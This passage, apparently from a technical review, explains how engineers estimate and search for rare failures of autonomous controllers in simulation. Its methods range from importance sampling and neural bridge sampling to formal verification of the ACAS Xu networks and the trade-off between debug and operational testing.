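The 94.6% and 3.1% are collision rates in the search, where a trained model chooses the noise. They do not estimate how often the truck would crash, and AST's higher rate does not mean the truck is more dangerous. Only the 2,000 plain runs measure crash frequency directly. They had no collisions, which is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 0.15% in this one scenario if the noise is as bad as the specification allows. The team would have had to reweight the other runs to get a failure probability from them.

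DiFS probably had a low failure rate because it had not finished training. The team kept the least safe 30% of sequences in each round, and under the method's stopping rule, about 30% of sequences should fail by the end of training. They say their simulation environment limited the training time. Even so, at $1.20 per hour of computing, each collision in the evaluation cost about 52 cents with DiFS and 2 cents with AST.

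Nine of the DiFS runs ended in collisions, and another ten were near-misses. Warner and colleagues classed four of the collisions as physically unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than its limit of 7 metres per second squared, and attributed the other five to the planner. But on average, the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, so braking earlier might have prevented some of the "unavoidable" collisions too.

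A log-probability is a sum over time steps, so it depends partly on how long the run lasts. Two standard normal errors contribute −2.8 per step on average, so ordinary noise would total about −1,400 over 500 steps and about −2,800 over 1,000. DiFS seems to have found far likelier failures, since a difference of 1,379 in log-probability would make them about 10⁵⁹⁹ times as dense, but a difference in run length could produce a gap of that size. The sums for AST and DiFS stop at the collision, while those for plain runs without a collision cover the whole simulation. Warner and colleagues' statement that DiFS failures were about as likely as plain runs is therefore weakly supported. A fairer comparison would subtract the total that ordinary noise would give over the same number of steps.

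The AST failures resembled one another, which the team calls *mode collapse*. To see what 300 of them had in common, the team used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. They grouped the patterns into three types of noise, and each type caused collisions again when they replayed it in the original scenario and in similar ones. DiFS may find more varied failures, but nine collisions are too few to show it.

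An engineer can check whether a real sensor ever produces the replayed patterns. To cause a collision, the noise had to push the other vehicle's perceived position to the left for a sustained period. The input model treats errors as independent, so if a badly aligned sensor can cause such a push, the log-probabilities make a collision look much less likely than it is.

### Peak density and total probability

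Even with a correct input model and runs of equal length, the likeliest failure is a poor guide to how often a controller fails. Failure probability depends on the density of the failures and the size of the region they fill. If all of A's failures were as dense as its likeliest one, they would have to fill an area of 0.59 to produce A's failure probability. B's would have to fill only 0.0003. A's failure region is in effect about 1,900 times as large as B's, so A fails more often even though B's likeliest failure is 34 times as dense as A's.

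In long runs, the likeliest failure may not look like a typical one. For the controller that averages 25 errors, the likeliest failure is 25 almost identical errors of about 1. In practice, the errors in a failing run would scatter widely around an average just above 1, so an engineer who searched the logs for 25 identical errors would find nothing. Each of these scattered runs typically has a probability density hundreds of thousands of times lower than that of the likeliest failure, but there are so many of them that they account for nearly all of the failure probability.

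Peak density is a better guide to failure probability when the failure regions have similar shapes. If an update moves A's failure boundary from 4 to 4.5, the density of its most likely failure falls by a factor of 8 and its failure probability by a factor of 9. Peak density also ranks A and B correctly when the sensor noise is halved, since B then fails more often.

An engineer may not need a probability to debug a controller. The most likely failure is a complete run that the engineer can replay, and the disturbances that cause it are less unusual than those behind any other failure. B's most likely failure points to a small fault close to normal operation, which may be easy to fix. The three-aircraft failures were useful to the ACAS X developers for the same reason, although nobody had calculated how often they would happen.

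A tester who needs both answers can estimate the whole failure distribution. Moss and colleagues point out that the most likely failure is then easy to find, because it is the point in the estimated failure region with the highest input density.

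## Estimating how often a controller fails

The most direct way to estimate a failure probability is *plain sampling*, which draws disturbances from the input model, simulates a run with each, and counts the failures. If k of n runs fail, the estimate is k/n. This is correct on average for any controller, but when failures are rare, an accurate estimate can take millions of runs.

### What plain sampling costs

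Write P for the failure probability P(F). If the runs are independent, k/n has a standard deviation of √(P(1 − P)/n). Dividing this by P gives the relative error:

√((1 − P)/(Pn)) ≈ 1/√(Pn).

Estimating a controller's failure probability P with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. Since n runs produce Pn failures on average, this requires about 3.2 million runs for controller A and 180 million for controller B.

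If no run fails, the estimate is zero, but the tester can still calculate an upper bound. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − P)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of P that makes this chance 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − P) is about −P, the bound is close to 3/n. The truck planner's limit of about 0.15% after 2,000 clean runs comes from this rule. One failure raises the 95% bound to 4.7/n. With no failures, the bound at 99.9999% confidence is 13.8/n.

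In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a company that decides one accident caused by its car would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the 3/n rule, the company would need 300 million miles without such an accident to be 95% confident that the rate is no more than one per 100 million miles, which is also roughly the rate of road deaths in the United States. A hundred trucks driving day and night at 50 miles per hour would take about seven years to cover 300 million miles. If the developers changed the software in the meantime, they would have to start again or argue that the earlier miles still count.

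A short test can easily miss the problem altogether. After 1/P runs, the tester still has a 37% chance of having seen no failure, and after 2/P runs the chance is 14%. (Uesato and colleagues put the second figure above 50%, but it is close to e⁻².)

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing test cases from a *proposal distribution* q in which failures are more common, then correcting for the change. The correction comes from multiplying and dividing by q:

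P(F) = ∫ p(x) dx = ∫ [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx, both taken over all x in F.

The second integral is an average over draws from q. The tester simulates n draws, gives each failing run the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x) and each safe run zero, and averages the results. If q makes a failure 1,000 times as likely as p does, that failure gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is unbiased as long as every failure possible under p is also possible under q.

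The choice of q determines how much the estimate varies. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, give its variance as

(1/n) × (∫ p(x)²/q(x) dx − P(F)²), with the integral over F.

The variance is zero if the proposal q is the distribution of failures, p(x | F). Every weight then equals P(F), so one run would give the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because writing it down requires the unknown P(F), but practical methods try to approximate the proposal. A bad choice of q can make the variance larger than that of plain sampling.

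For controller A, which fails when the distance error e₁ exceeds 4, a natural proposal keeps the shape of the bell curve for e₁ and moves its centre from 0 to 4. About half of the draws then fail. The weight of a failing run is

w = exp(−e₁²/2) / exp(−(e₁ − 4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4e₁),

which is 0.00034 at e₁ = 4 and 0.000006 at e₁ = 5. Putting this proposal into the variance formula gives a relative error of √(4.5/n). A 10% error therefore takes about 450 runs, some 7,000 times fewer than plain sampling.

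### Failures on the side nobody sampled

Suppose the controller also fails when e₁ is below −4. By symmetry, its failure probability doubles to 6.3 in 100,000. If the tester keeps the proposal centred at 4, a draw below −4 is 8 standard deviations from the centre and has a probability of about 6 in 10¹⁶, so 450 runs will almost certainly not include one. The estimate is then about 3.2 in 100,000, half the true value, but the error calculated from the spread of the weights is still only about 10%.

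The estimate is still unbiased, but that guarantees little about the result of any one experiment. A failure at e₁ = −4 would have a weight of about 26 billion, so one such run among 450 would give a "probability" of about 59 million. Over an enormous number of repetitions, these rare, impossibly large estimates would offset the many estimates that are half the true value.

Repeating the test with new random numbers gives the same wrong answer. A tester can discover the mistake only by sampling elsewhere, so a good method has to include a search for several failure regions before choosing a proposal distribution.

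### Multilevel splitting

One way to avoid guessing where the failures are is to approach them in stages. Multilevel splitting does this using a safety margin for each run, as DiFS does:

1. Draw a set of disturbance sequences from the input model, simulate them, and sort them by margin.
2. Set a threshold that the worst 10% of runs fall below, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the remaining sequences until the set is back to its original size.
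4. Change each copy by small random steps that respect the input model, and reject any step that takes the run back above the threshold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the threshold reaches failure.
6. Multiply the shares that survived each stage.

For controller A, the thresholds on e₁ would be about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72, with a tenth of each set exceeding the next threshold. About 32% of the last set exceeds 4, so the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.32, or 3.2 in 100,000. No stage requires estimating a probability below one in ten.

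If the samples at each stage were independent, splitting would need about 19,000 runs for a 10% relative error. It needs more in practice, because each copy takes several steps, each requiring a simulation, before it differs enough from its original. This is far more than the 450 runs needed with the well-chosen proposal, but the tester doesn't have to know where the failures are. If the margin shrinks as e₁ moves away from zero in either direction, the first set contains errors of both signs, and splitting follows both towards failure.

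The method depends on a margin that shrinks gradually as failure approaches, so it could miss controller B's tiny disc just as a gradient attack could.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method also works in stages, but uses them to find a proposal for importance sampling. The tester picks a family of distributions, such as bell curves with an adjustable centre, then repeatedly simulates draws from the current proposal, selects the 10% closest to failure, and fits the next proposal to them. The fit weights each draw by p(x)/q(x) to account for how likely the draw is under the input model.

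For controller A, with a bell curve of fixed width and a large number of draws, the centre moves from 0 to 1.76, then to 3.32, then to 4.23. The draws selected for the second move lie above 3.04, and those selected for the third are all failures. The final proposal is about as good as the one centred at 4, and the method finds it without anyone having to map out the failure set.

The chosen family limits what the method can find. For the controller that fails on both sides, a curve of fixed width would stay near zero, because the selected draws on the left and right balance out. If the width can also change, the method converges to a curve centred at zero with a standard deviation of about 4.2. This proposal covers both failure regions and reaches a 10% error in about 1,750 runs. But when a bell curve widens in hundreds of dimensions, most of its draws are disturbances that hardly ever occur,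 so for long runs testers need families that can put probability in several separate places.

### Neural bridge sampling

In 2020, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, combined the staged approach with gradients. Their method replaces splitting's hard thresholds with a penalty. If m(x) is the distance by which a run avoids failure, with m(x) = 0 for a failing run, stage k samples from a density proportional to

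p(x) exp(−βₖ m(x)).

At β = 0 this is the input model, and as β grows it approaches the distribution of failures. The method works as follows:

1. Draw sequences from the input model and simulate them.
2. Choose the next β as large as possible while the new distribution still overlaps well with the current one.
3. Resample the sequences so that those closer to failure appear more often.
4. Move each sequence using two gradients, one that keeps it likely under the input model and one that reduces its margin.
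5. Train a neural network to warp the samples into a standard bell curve. Successive stages look more alike after warping.
6. Use the samples from both stages to estimate the ratio between their total probabilities.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until a set share of the samples fail, then multiply all the ratios by that share.

Step 6 is the "bridge". It uses samples from both distributions in each pair, so its error depends on how much the two overlap. The warping helps by increasing that overlap.

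Sinha and colleagues allowed each method the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the problem, and repeated each estimate ten times. The errors below are square roots of their published mean-square errors. For the two racing controllers, the errors include only the variation between repetitions.

| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
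|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing controller 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing controller 2 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Neural bridge sampling had the smallest error every time, although 48% is still a large error. Splitting did worse than plain sampling on the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The failure region there is so irregular that small random steps explore it badly.

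Formal verification had proved that the mountain car's neural network reaches a required score from every starting position in a given range, provided the car starts at rest. When Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed, the network failed in 1.6 of every 100,000 runs. The proof was still valid, because it covered only runs that start at rest.

Average performance is a poor substitute for a failure rate. The two racing controllers, which steer a simulated car from images, had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but the one with the higher average had a disastrous lap about 2.6 times as often. Plain sampling with the ordinary budget could not tell the two apart at such low scores. The reference figures came from 2 million runs of each controller, at up to a minute per run, and these included only about 50 failures for one controller and 19 for the other.

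In theory, the number of simulations that neural bridge sampling needs for a given accuracy grows with the square of log P, where P is the failure probability, while plain sampling's grows with 1/P. The advantage of neural bridge sampling therefore increases as failures become rarer. In a simple test problem, plain sampling was more efficient for events more common than about one in a thousand, because neural bridge sampling's extra steps took more computation than they saved.

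### Replacing most runs with a surrogate

If each simulation is slow, even 50,000 may be too many. A *surrogate* is a fast statistical model that is fitted to a small number of simulations and predicts the outcomes of others. Moss and colleagues used one to test a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They varied the distance to the runway and the angle of descent, and counted a failure whenever the network did not find the runway.

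The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts the chance of failure at any point and how uncertain that prediction is. In each round, the algorithm picks three new points to simulate: one where the surrogate is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one drawn from the predicted failure region. The input model influences all three choices, so the algorithm prioritizes likely conditions. It then refits the surrogate and starts the next round.

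After 333 rounds, or 999 simulated images, the algorithm had found 571 failures. Moss and colleagues then used the surrogate to predict the outcome at each point of a 500 × 500 grid and added up the predicted failures, weighting each by its probability under the input model. The estimated failure probability was 0.58%, and it had stabilized after a little over 400 images. Plain sampling would have found about 6 failures in 999 images, and its estimate would have had a relative error of about 40%.

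Nobody knows the true value for the runway detector. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method was within 1% after 999 evaluations. The same surrogate fitted to evenly spread random points was wrong by 26%, 17% and 5%, so most of the accuracy came from choosing the points well. All of these problems had only two inputs. A grid like this is impossible with the hundreds of disturbances in a long run, and a surrogate is also harder to fit.

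The final calculation uses the surrogate's predictions, so the estimate leaves out any failure region the surrogate misses. Renganathan and Booth correct for this by adding two terms. The first is the failure probability according to the surrogate, computed from a very large number of quick predictions. The second is an importance-sampling estimate of the surrogate's error, computed from the real simulations. A simulated failure that the surrogate predicted to be safe adds its weight to the total, and a false alarm subtracts its weight.

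The algorithm also draws a gradually shrinking share of the simulations from the input model, whatever the surrogate predicts. On a test function with four separate failure regions, the five starting points missed three of them, but the algorithm found all four within 45 evaluations. The estimate settled after about 100 evaluations for a failure probability of 0.2%, and after about 200 for one of 0.009%.

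Renganathan and Booth prove that their method eventually explores everywhere and doesn't miss a failure region, but the proof applies only as the number of simulations grows without limit. The test function is also smooth and its output is graded, so a high value at one point suggests where to look next. When a simulator reports only success or failure, a small failure region that the surrogate doesn't predict goes undetected until a sample lands in it.

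### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, worked on this problem, in which each run either fails or doesn't, and the agent fails so rarely that there are hardly any failures to learn from. They learned from earlier versions of the same agent, which fail much more often. Developers already have these data, because training an agent by trial and error produces hundreds of thousands of recorded runs.

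A neural network trained on these records predicts the chance of failure from a run's starting conditions and from how far the controller's training had progressed. To search for a failure, the algorithm draws thousands of starting conditions from the input model and simulates only the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. If the run is safe, it draws a new batch. A prediction takes almost no computation compared with a simulation.

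The algorithm estimates the failure rate by importance sampling, using the same predictor. Randomness during the run also affects the outcome, so each starting condition x has a failure probability f(x) between 0 and 1. The estimate's variance is lowest when starting conditions are sampled in proportion to p(x)√f(x), where p is the input model. To sample this way, the algorithm draws x from p and keeps it with probability √f(x), using the predictor's value for f. It simulates only the cases it keeps and weights each failure by c/√f(x), where c is the average of √f over p.

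The experiments used two simulated agents. One drove a racing car around randomly generated tracks, and a failure was any collision with a wall. The other had to keep a humanoid body with 21 joints standing, and a failure was a fall. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, after training for about 300,000 episodes. The table gives the number of episodes each task took. For searches, the numbers are medians over five agents.

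| Task | Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Plain sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| | Predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the rate within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | Plain sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| | Predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, took about 10,000 episodes for the median agent. For one of the five agents it found no failures, because that agent had learned to handle all of those starting conditions but could still fail from others.

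The predictor made the search for failures about 3,300 times more efficient, but the rate estimate only 34 times more efficient. A search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate of the rate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion. Advertised speed-ups for finding failures are therefore a poor guide to the effort needed to measure how often they occur.

Uesato and colleagues also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of a humanoid agent saved at different points in training. With plain sampling, 36 of the 50 had no recorded failures, so the tester could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the predictor's estimates fell less than a third as often as the one plain sampling would have chosen. Safety didn't improve steadily during training, and the last version would have been a poor choice.

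All of this assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways, but their failure rates can be very different. Suppose a weak agent falls half the time from one starting pose and one time in 50 from another, and the strong agent is 1,000 times less likely to fall from either. A predictor trained on the weak agent overestimates the strong agent's chance of falling from each pose by a factor of 1,000, but it still ranks the poses correctly, and the common factor cancels out of the weights.

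But if the strong agent has developed a new way of failing, the predictor may rate those cases as safe, and the estimate will be too low for the same reason as in the example with e₁ below −4. Uesato and colleagues suggest some protections. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate danger, and the humanoid predictor was designed to give higher probabilities to unfamiliar poses. A tester can also run plain sampling alongside, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. In their experiments, the assumption held well enough that the estimates agreed with the rates from 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones, though a developer who could run that many episodes would not need the predictor.

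Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tested the predictor independently on a learned braking controller. Over ten searches on a road with a patch of different friction, plain sampling took about 30,300 episodes per failure and the predictor took 24. But the predictor's performance varied widely depending on how training had gone. They attribute this to uneven improvement during training, which means that earlier failures may not help much in predicting how the final controller fails. They replaced the predictor with a mixture of bell curves fitted to known failures, which needed 6 episodes on average and could also include cases from experts or the real world.

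### Guarantees for a limited number of runs

A certifier would like a bound that holds even if the proposal is bad. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived one that is valid for a limited number of runs. They draw a share α of the test cases from a distribution concentrated on suspected failures and the rest from the input model. The proposal density is then never less than (1 − α)p(x), so no weight can exceed

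W = 1/(1 − α).

This rules out weights of 26 billion. With a cap on the weights, a standard inequality gives an upper bound that holds with probability 1 − β:

P(F) ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)).

Z is the importance-sampling estimate, V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes, and β is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. A better proposal reduces V, which makes the second term smaller. The third term accounts for failures the proposal may have missed.

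Dietrich and colleagues tried the bound on a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. The quadrotor failed in about 1.37% of runs. With a million runs and β set to one in a million, their bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for plain sampling. The usual advantage is probably a little smaller than this, because the formula gives about 1.39% on average even with a perfect choice of suspected failures, and their choice left some failures out.

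The guarantee helps less when failures are very rare. At 95% confidence, the third term is about 8.6W/n, and W is always more than 1, so the method can't certify a failure rate below about 9/n, however good the proposal is. Certifying a failure rate of one in a million takes almost 9 million runs, about three times as many as plain sampling would need if none of its runs failed.

The controller with two failure regions shows why the bound has to be so loose. Suppose half of 450 test cases come from the curve centred at 4 and half from the input model. The chance that any of them falls below −4 is still less than 1%, so the estimate will again be about half the true value. The bound is near 4%, which is correct but about 600 times the true rate. Without any assumption about the shape of the failure set, 450 runs can't rule out a large failure region that none of them reached. To certify a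 failure rate of one in a million with a few thousand runs, a tester has to assume something about where failures can be, for example that the margin shrinks smoothly as inputs get closer to failure. The tester also has to support that assumption with evidence about the system.

### From the simulator to the road

These methods measure how often a controller fails in a simulator. More runs don't reduce errors in the simulator, and the confidence interval doesn't account for them. For example, if controller A's real brakes are slightly weaker than the simulated ones, it may fail at a distance error of 3.8 instead of 4. Its failure probability is then 7.2 in 100,000, about 2.3 times the simulated value. Reducing the sampling error from 10% to 1% could take millions of runs, and the estimate would still be wrong by more than a factor of two.

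Dietrich and colleagues included a mismatch of this kind in one of their experiments. They took the set of starting positions and speeds from which a car that could brake at 8 metres per second squared would avoid hitting the one ahead, then simulated cars that braked at only 3 metres per second squared. About 0.8% of the supposedly safe starting points led to a collision, and nearly all of these were close to the edge of the set.

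The accuracy figures for neural bridge sampling, the failure predictor and the quadrotor bound all come from comparisons with very large plain samples (up to 100 million runs) in the same simulator. These comparisons test the sampling methods well, but they can't reveal an error in the simulator or the input model. Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between the assumed and the real environment could make developers overconfident.

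For the runway detector, Moss and colleagues propose flying some of the simulated conditions that are safe and comparing the detector's outputs with those from the simulator. This would show whether the simulated images are realistic enough for the detector to succeed and fail under the same conditions in both. It would not cover the steep or low approaches that are too dangerous to fly, where the simulator may be least accurate.

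Checking a predicted failure rate takes a long record of real use. Suppose a simulator predicts one collision per million miles, and a fleet operator wants to know whether the true rate is at least twice as high. If the prediction is right, the fleet should have about 10 collisions in 10 million miles. The operator could reject the prediction if there are 16 or more, which would happen less than 5% of the time if it were right. If the true rate were double, the fleet would reach 16 collisions about 84% of the time. For deaths, at a predicted rate of one per 100 million miles, the same check would take a billion miles.

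The comparison is fair only if the simulated runs match the fleet's mix of roads, weather and traffic, and both counts use the same definition of a collision, including minor contacts and those another driver caused. If the developers update the controller partway through, the fleet's record mixes two failure rates.

An operator can check the predicted rates of more frequent events much sooner. If the simulator predicts one emergency stop per thousand miles, 10,000 miles are enough to detect a doubled rate. A large discrepancy would be a good reason to distrust the predicted collision rate as well. Agreement would be weaker evidence in favor of that rate, since a simulator can reproduce ordinary emergency stops and still leave out the rare combination of events that leads to a death.

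## Exhaustive search or likelihood-weighted testing

An estimated failure rate leaves some doubt about failures that did not appear in the samples. Exhaustive search is meant to remove that doubt by covering every input in a set, however unlikely. The amount of computation this takes depends mainly on the number of inputs.

### Covering every input

The simplest exhaustive method is a dense grid. Controller B's failure disc has a radius of 0.01, so a grid is certain to hit it only if every point in the square where both errors run from −5 to 5 is within 0.01 of a grid point. The centre of a grid cell is s/√2 from its corners, where s is the spacing, so s can be at most 0.0141. This gives 707 points per side, or about 500,000 runs. Plain sampling from the input model would take about 5.4 million runs to have a 95% chance of hitting the disc, so with only two inputs the grid takes fewer runs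 and is certain to hit it.

With six inputs and a six-dimensional ball of the same radius, the centre of a cell is s√6/2 from its corners, so the grid needs 1,225 points per side, or 3.4 × 10¹⁸ runs. At a million runs per second, this would take over 100,000 years. The tester also has to know the size of the failure region in advance. If B's disc had a radius of 0.005, the grid of 500,000 points would miss it about 60% of the time.

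*Neural-network verification* also covers the points between grid points, because it calculates with whole ranges of inputs. For example, suppose a tiny network outputs max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), which must stay below 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1. Each term is between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2, which is too loose a bound to prove the property. The verifier therefore splits the range at zero. The first term is zero for negative x and the second is zero for positive x, so the sum is at most 1 in both halves, which completes the proof.

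Researchers call this cycle *branch and bound*. α,β-CROWN, the program that won a 2026 competition for verifiers, combines it with tighter bounds and runs it on graphics processors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the competition's rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits for one set of problems can total at most six hours. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and scores nothing if it runs out of time.

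A proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, while a computer rounds its results. Until 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct for the same problem. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rule for this reason.

### Covering every state of the loop

A verified network can still cause an accident, because the proof covers only one decision and an accident may result from a series of them. *Reachability analysis* covers whole runs. It begins with a set containing every possible starting state, then repeatedly calculates a set containing every state the control loop could reach one step later. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps analysed.

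Suppose a vehicle starts up to 5 metres from a line and has to stay within 10 metres of it. Every second it moves back by half its estimated distance, p + e, where p is the true distance and the error e is at most 0.5 metres in either direction. The new distance is

p − 0.5(p + e) = 0.5p − 0.5e.

The vehicle is therefore at most 2.75 metres from the line after one second and 1.63 metres after two, and it can never go beyond the 10-metre limit.

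A cruder analysis of the same vehicle treats the position and the correction as unrelated, so it has to allow for a vehicle 5 metres to the left that moves another 2.75 metres to the left. The bound grows to 7.75 metres after one second and 11.9 metres after two, and the proof fails even though the vehicle is safe. In long runs, this looseness can build up until the bounds are useless.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) says that closed-loop analysis is useful for checking safety over a limited time, and that its efficiency depends greatly on the system's dynamics and range of inputs. The paper proposes an alternative that covers unlimited time. Engineers first prove which actions are safe for the physical system, and a verifier then checks that the network takes only those actions, so the verifier doesn't have to analyse the network and the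 physics together.

### Collisions in the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the variant of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, avoids collisions by turning. For an early prototype, researchers compressed a large table of rules by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks, each with 6 layers of 50 units. These networks became a standard test for verifiers, but verifiers have mostly checked their decisions one at a time. For example, one property requires a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A network could satisfy this property and still turn too late, or cancel the turn a second later.

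Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop by working backwards from collisions:

1. Take every unsafe state, meaning that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation left. Divide these states into small sets by position, speed and heading.
2. For each set and each possible turn command, calculate exactly which states could have led there one second earlier.
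3. Round those earlier states to a limited list of values, run the networks on each, and keep the states in which they would have given that command.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none are left, no run can end in that collision. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart in one of them, they are outside the system's operating range, and the search has found a complete run from normal flight to a collision.

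Because of the rounding, the method runs the networks on only a finite list of inputs, so it works for networks of any size. But it analyses a system that rounds its inputs, and a collision it finds could be an effect of the rounding. When the proof failed, Bak and Tran made the rounding finer until they found runs in which the original networks also led to a collision. They could prove the rounded system safe only under stricter assumptions about the speed of the aircraft it controls.

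They assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. All of these assumptions make collisions easier to avoid, so a proof of safety would have been weak evidence about real flights, where intruders turn and sensors are noisy. A collision under these assumptions is strong evidence of a fault in the prototype, though it does not show that later versions have the same fault.

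It also doesn't show how often aircraft would meet in this way. An intruder that holds its course is ordinary traffic, so the failure is easier to take seriously than one caused by a special pattern of pixels. To estimate how often the failure would occur, a tester would need a model of where encounters start and how fast the aircraft fly.

### Debug testing and operational testing

Software engineers have long disagreed about whether to use *debug testing*, which picks the inputs most likely to expose faults, or *operational testing*, which draws inputs from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs expected in use. In a 1998 paper, Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini compared the two by how reliable a program is after engineers fix the faults found with each method. By this measure, the number of faults found matters less than how often each fault would have caused a failure.

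The 5,000-year bugs mentioned earlier, from Adams's 1980 study of large IBM software systems, show how large the difference can be. Removing a hundred of them prevents 100/5,000 = 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2. An engineer who fixed only that one fault would have done ten times as much for reliability. (Accounts of the study differ on the share of such faults, from about a third to over 60%.)

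Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, apply the 1998 model to self-driving vehicles. Testing a vehicle in selected, difficult scenarios resembles debug testing, and driving ordinary miles resembles operational testing. In the simplest version of the model, a vehicle has one fault, which causes a failure with probability q per run in normal use. After t operational tests, the fault remains with probability (1 − q)ᵗ, so the expected failure probability is

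q(1 − q)ᵗ.

If each debug test exposes the fault with probability d, the result is q(1 − d)ᵗ. So debug testing is better when d is greater than q, but testers rarely know either number in advance.

Suppose a team can run 10,000 tests, and a fault causes failures in 1% of runs of one scenario type. For debug testing, the team divides driving into 100 scenario types and runs 100 tests of each.

| | Scenario makes up 0.1% of driving | Scenario makes up 20% of driving |
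|---|---|---|
| Chance that operational testing finds the fault | 10% | Almost 100% |
| Chance that debug testing finds it | 63% | 63% |
| Expected failures per million runs after operational testing | 9 | Almost 0 |
| Expected failures per million runs after debug testing | 4 | 732 |

Debug testing is better at finding the fault in the rare scenario, but this prevents only about 5 failures per million runs. Missing the fault in the common scenario leads to over 130 times as many failures. The team could avoid this by running more tests on common scenarios, but it would need at least a rough operational profile to do so. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better.

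The model assumes that a repair removes the whole fault and adds no new ones. This is a strong assumption for a learned controller, because retraining it to fix one failure can change its behaviour in unrelated situations.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, argue that operational testing suits neural networks better than debug testing. Developers expect a network to get some inputs wrong, and an individual error does little to help them find its cause. They need to know how accurate the network is in the particular place it will be used, such as a hospital with its own patients and scanners. Labelling the data can be expensive, since confirming a diagnosis may take a biopsy. Li and colleagues therefore choose a small set of images that produces about the same spread of activity in the network's last hidden layer as the full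 set. This method needed about half as many labelled images as random sampling to reach the same precision.

Their argument is weaker for controllers. A simulator detects collisions automatically, so labeling a run takes almost no extra work. A single failure can also be informative, as the conflicting messages between three aircraft were for ACAS X. But developers who retrain a network on individual failures still need operational tests to find out whether the new version is safer.

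### The argument for weighting tests by likelihood

The case for likelihood-weighted testing rests on four premises:

1. The expected harm from a failure is its probability multiplied by its severity.
2. The input model describes deployment well.
3. Nobody chooses inputs in order to cause a failure.
4. The budget is too small to test everything.

If all four conditions hold, testers should focus on the failures that contribute most to expected harm. Most of the methods described so far use probability alone, which is enough only if all failures are about equally severe.

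The figures below are invented, for a truck with two ways to fail.

| Failure | Probability per trip | Cost | Expected cost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrape against a barrier | 1 in 10,000 | $2,000 | $0.20 |
| Crash with a fuel tanker in a tunnel | 1 in 100 million | $1 billion | $10 |

The tunnel crash accounts for 98% of the expected cost. A tester who draws a million trips from the input model will see about 100 scrapes and has a 99% chance of seeing no tunnel crash. A search for the most likely failure would probably also return a scrape.

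Adding severity to the existing methods is simple in principle. If s(x) is the severity of a failing run x, the expected harm is

H = ∫ p(x)s(x) dx, taken over all x in F.

The best proposal distribution for estimating H by importance sampling is proportional to p(x)s(x) over the failures. In adaptive stress testing, the tester can add log s(x) to the bonus for a failure, so that the agent looks for the failure with the highest product of density and severity. Severity could reverse the ranking of controllers A and B. A fails about 57 times as often as B, so B would have the higher expected harm if its failures were on average more than about 57 times as severe as A's.

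The probability of the tunnel crash is hard to estimate. If it could be anywhere between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 100 million per trip, the crash's expected cost is between half and 50 times that of the scrapes, and no practical amount of driving would narrow this range. Engineers may do better to limit the truck's speed in tunnels or keep it away from tankers, which would help even if nobody knows the probability. A regulator may also refuse to accept a small chance of a catastrophe in exchange for fewer scrapes, and would then reject the first premise.

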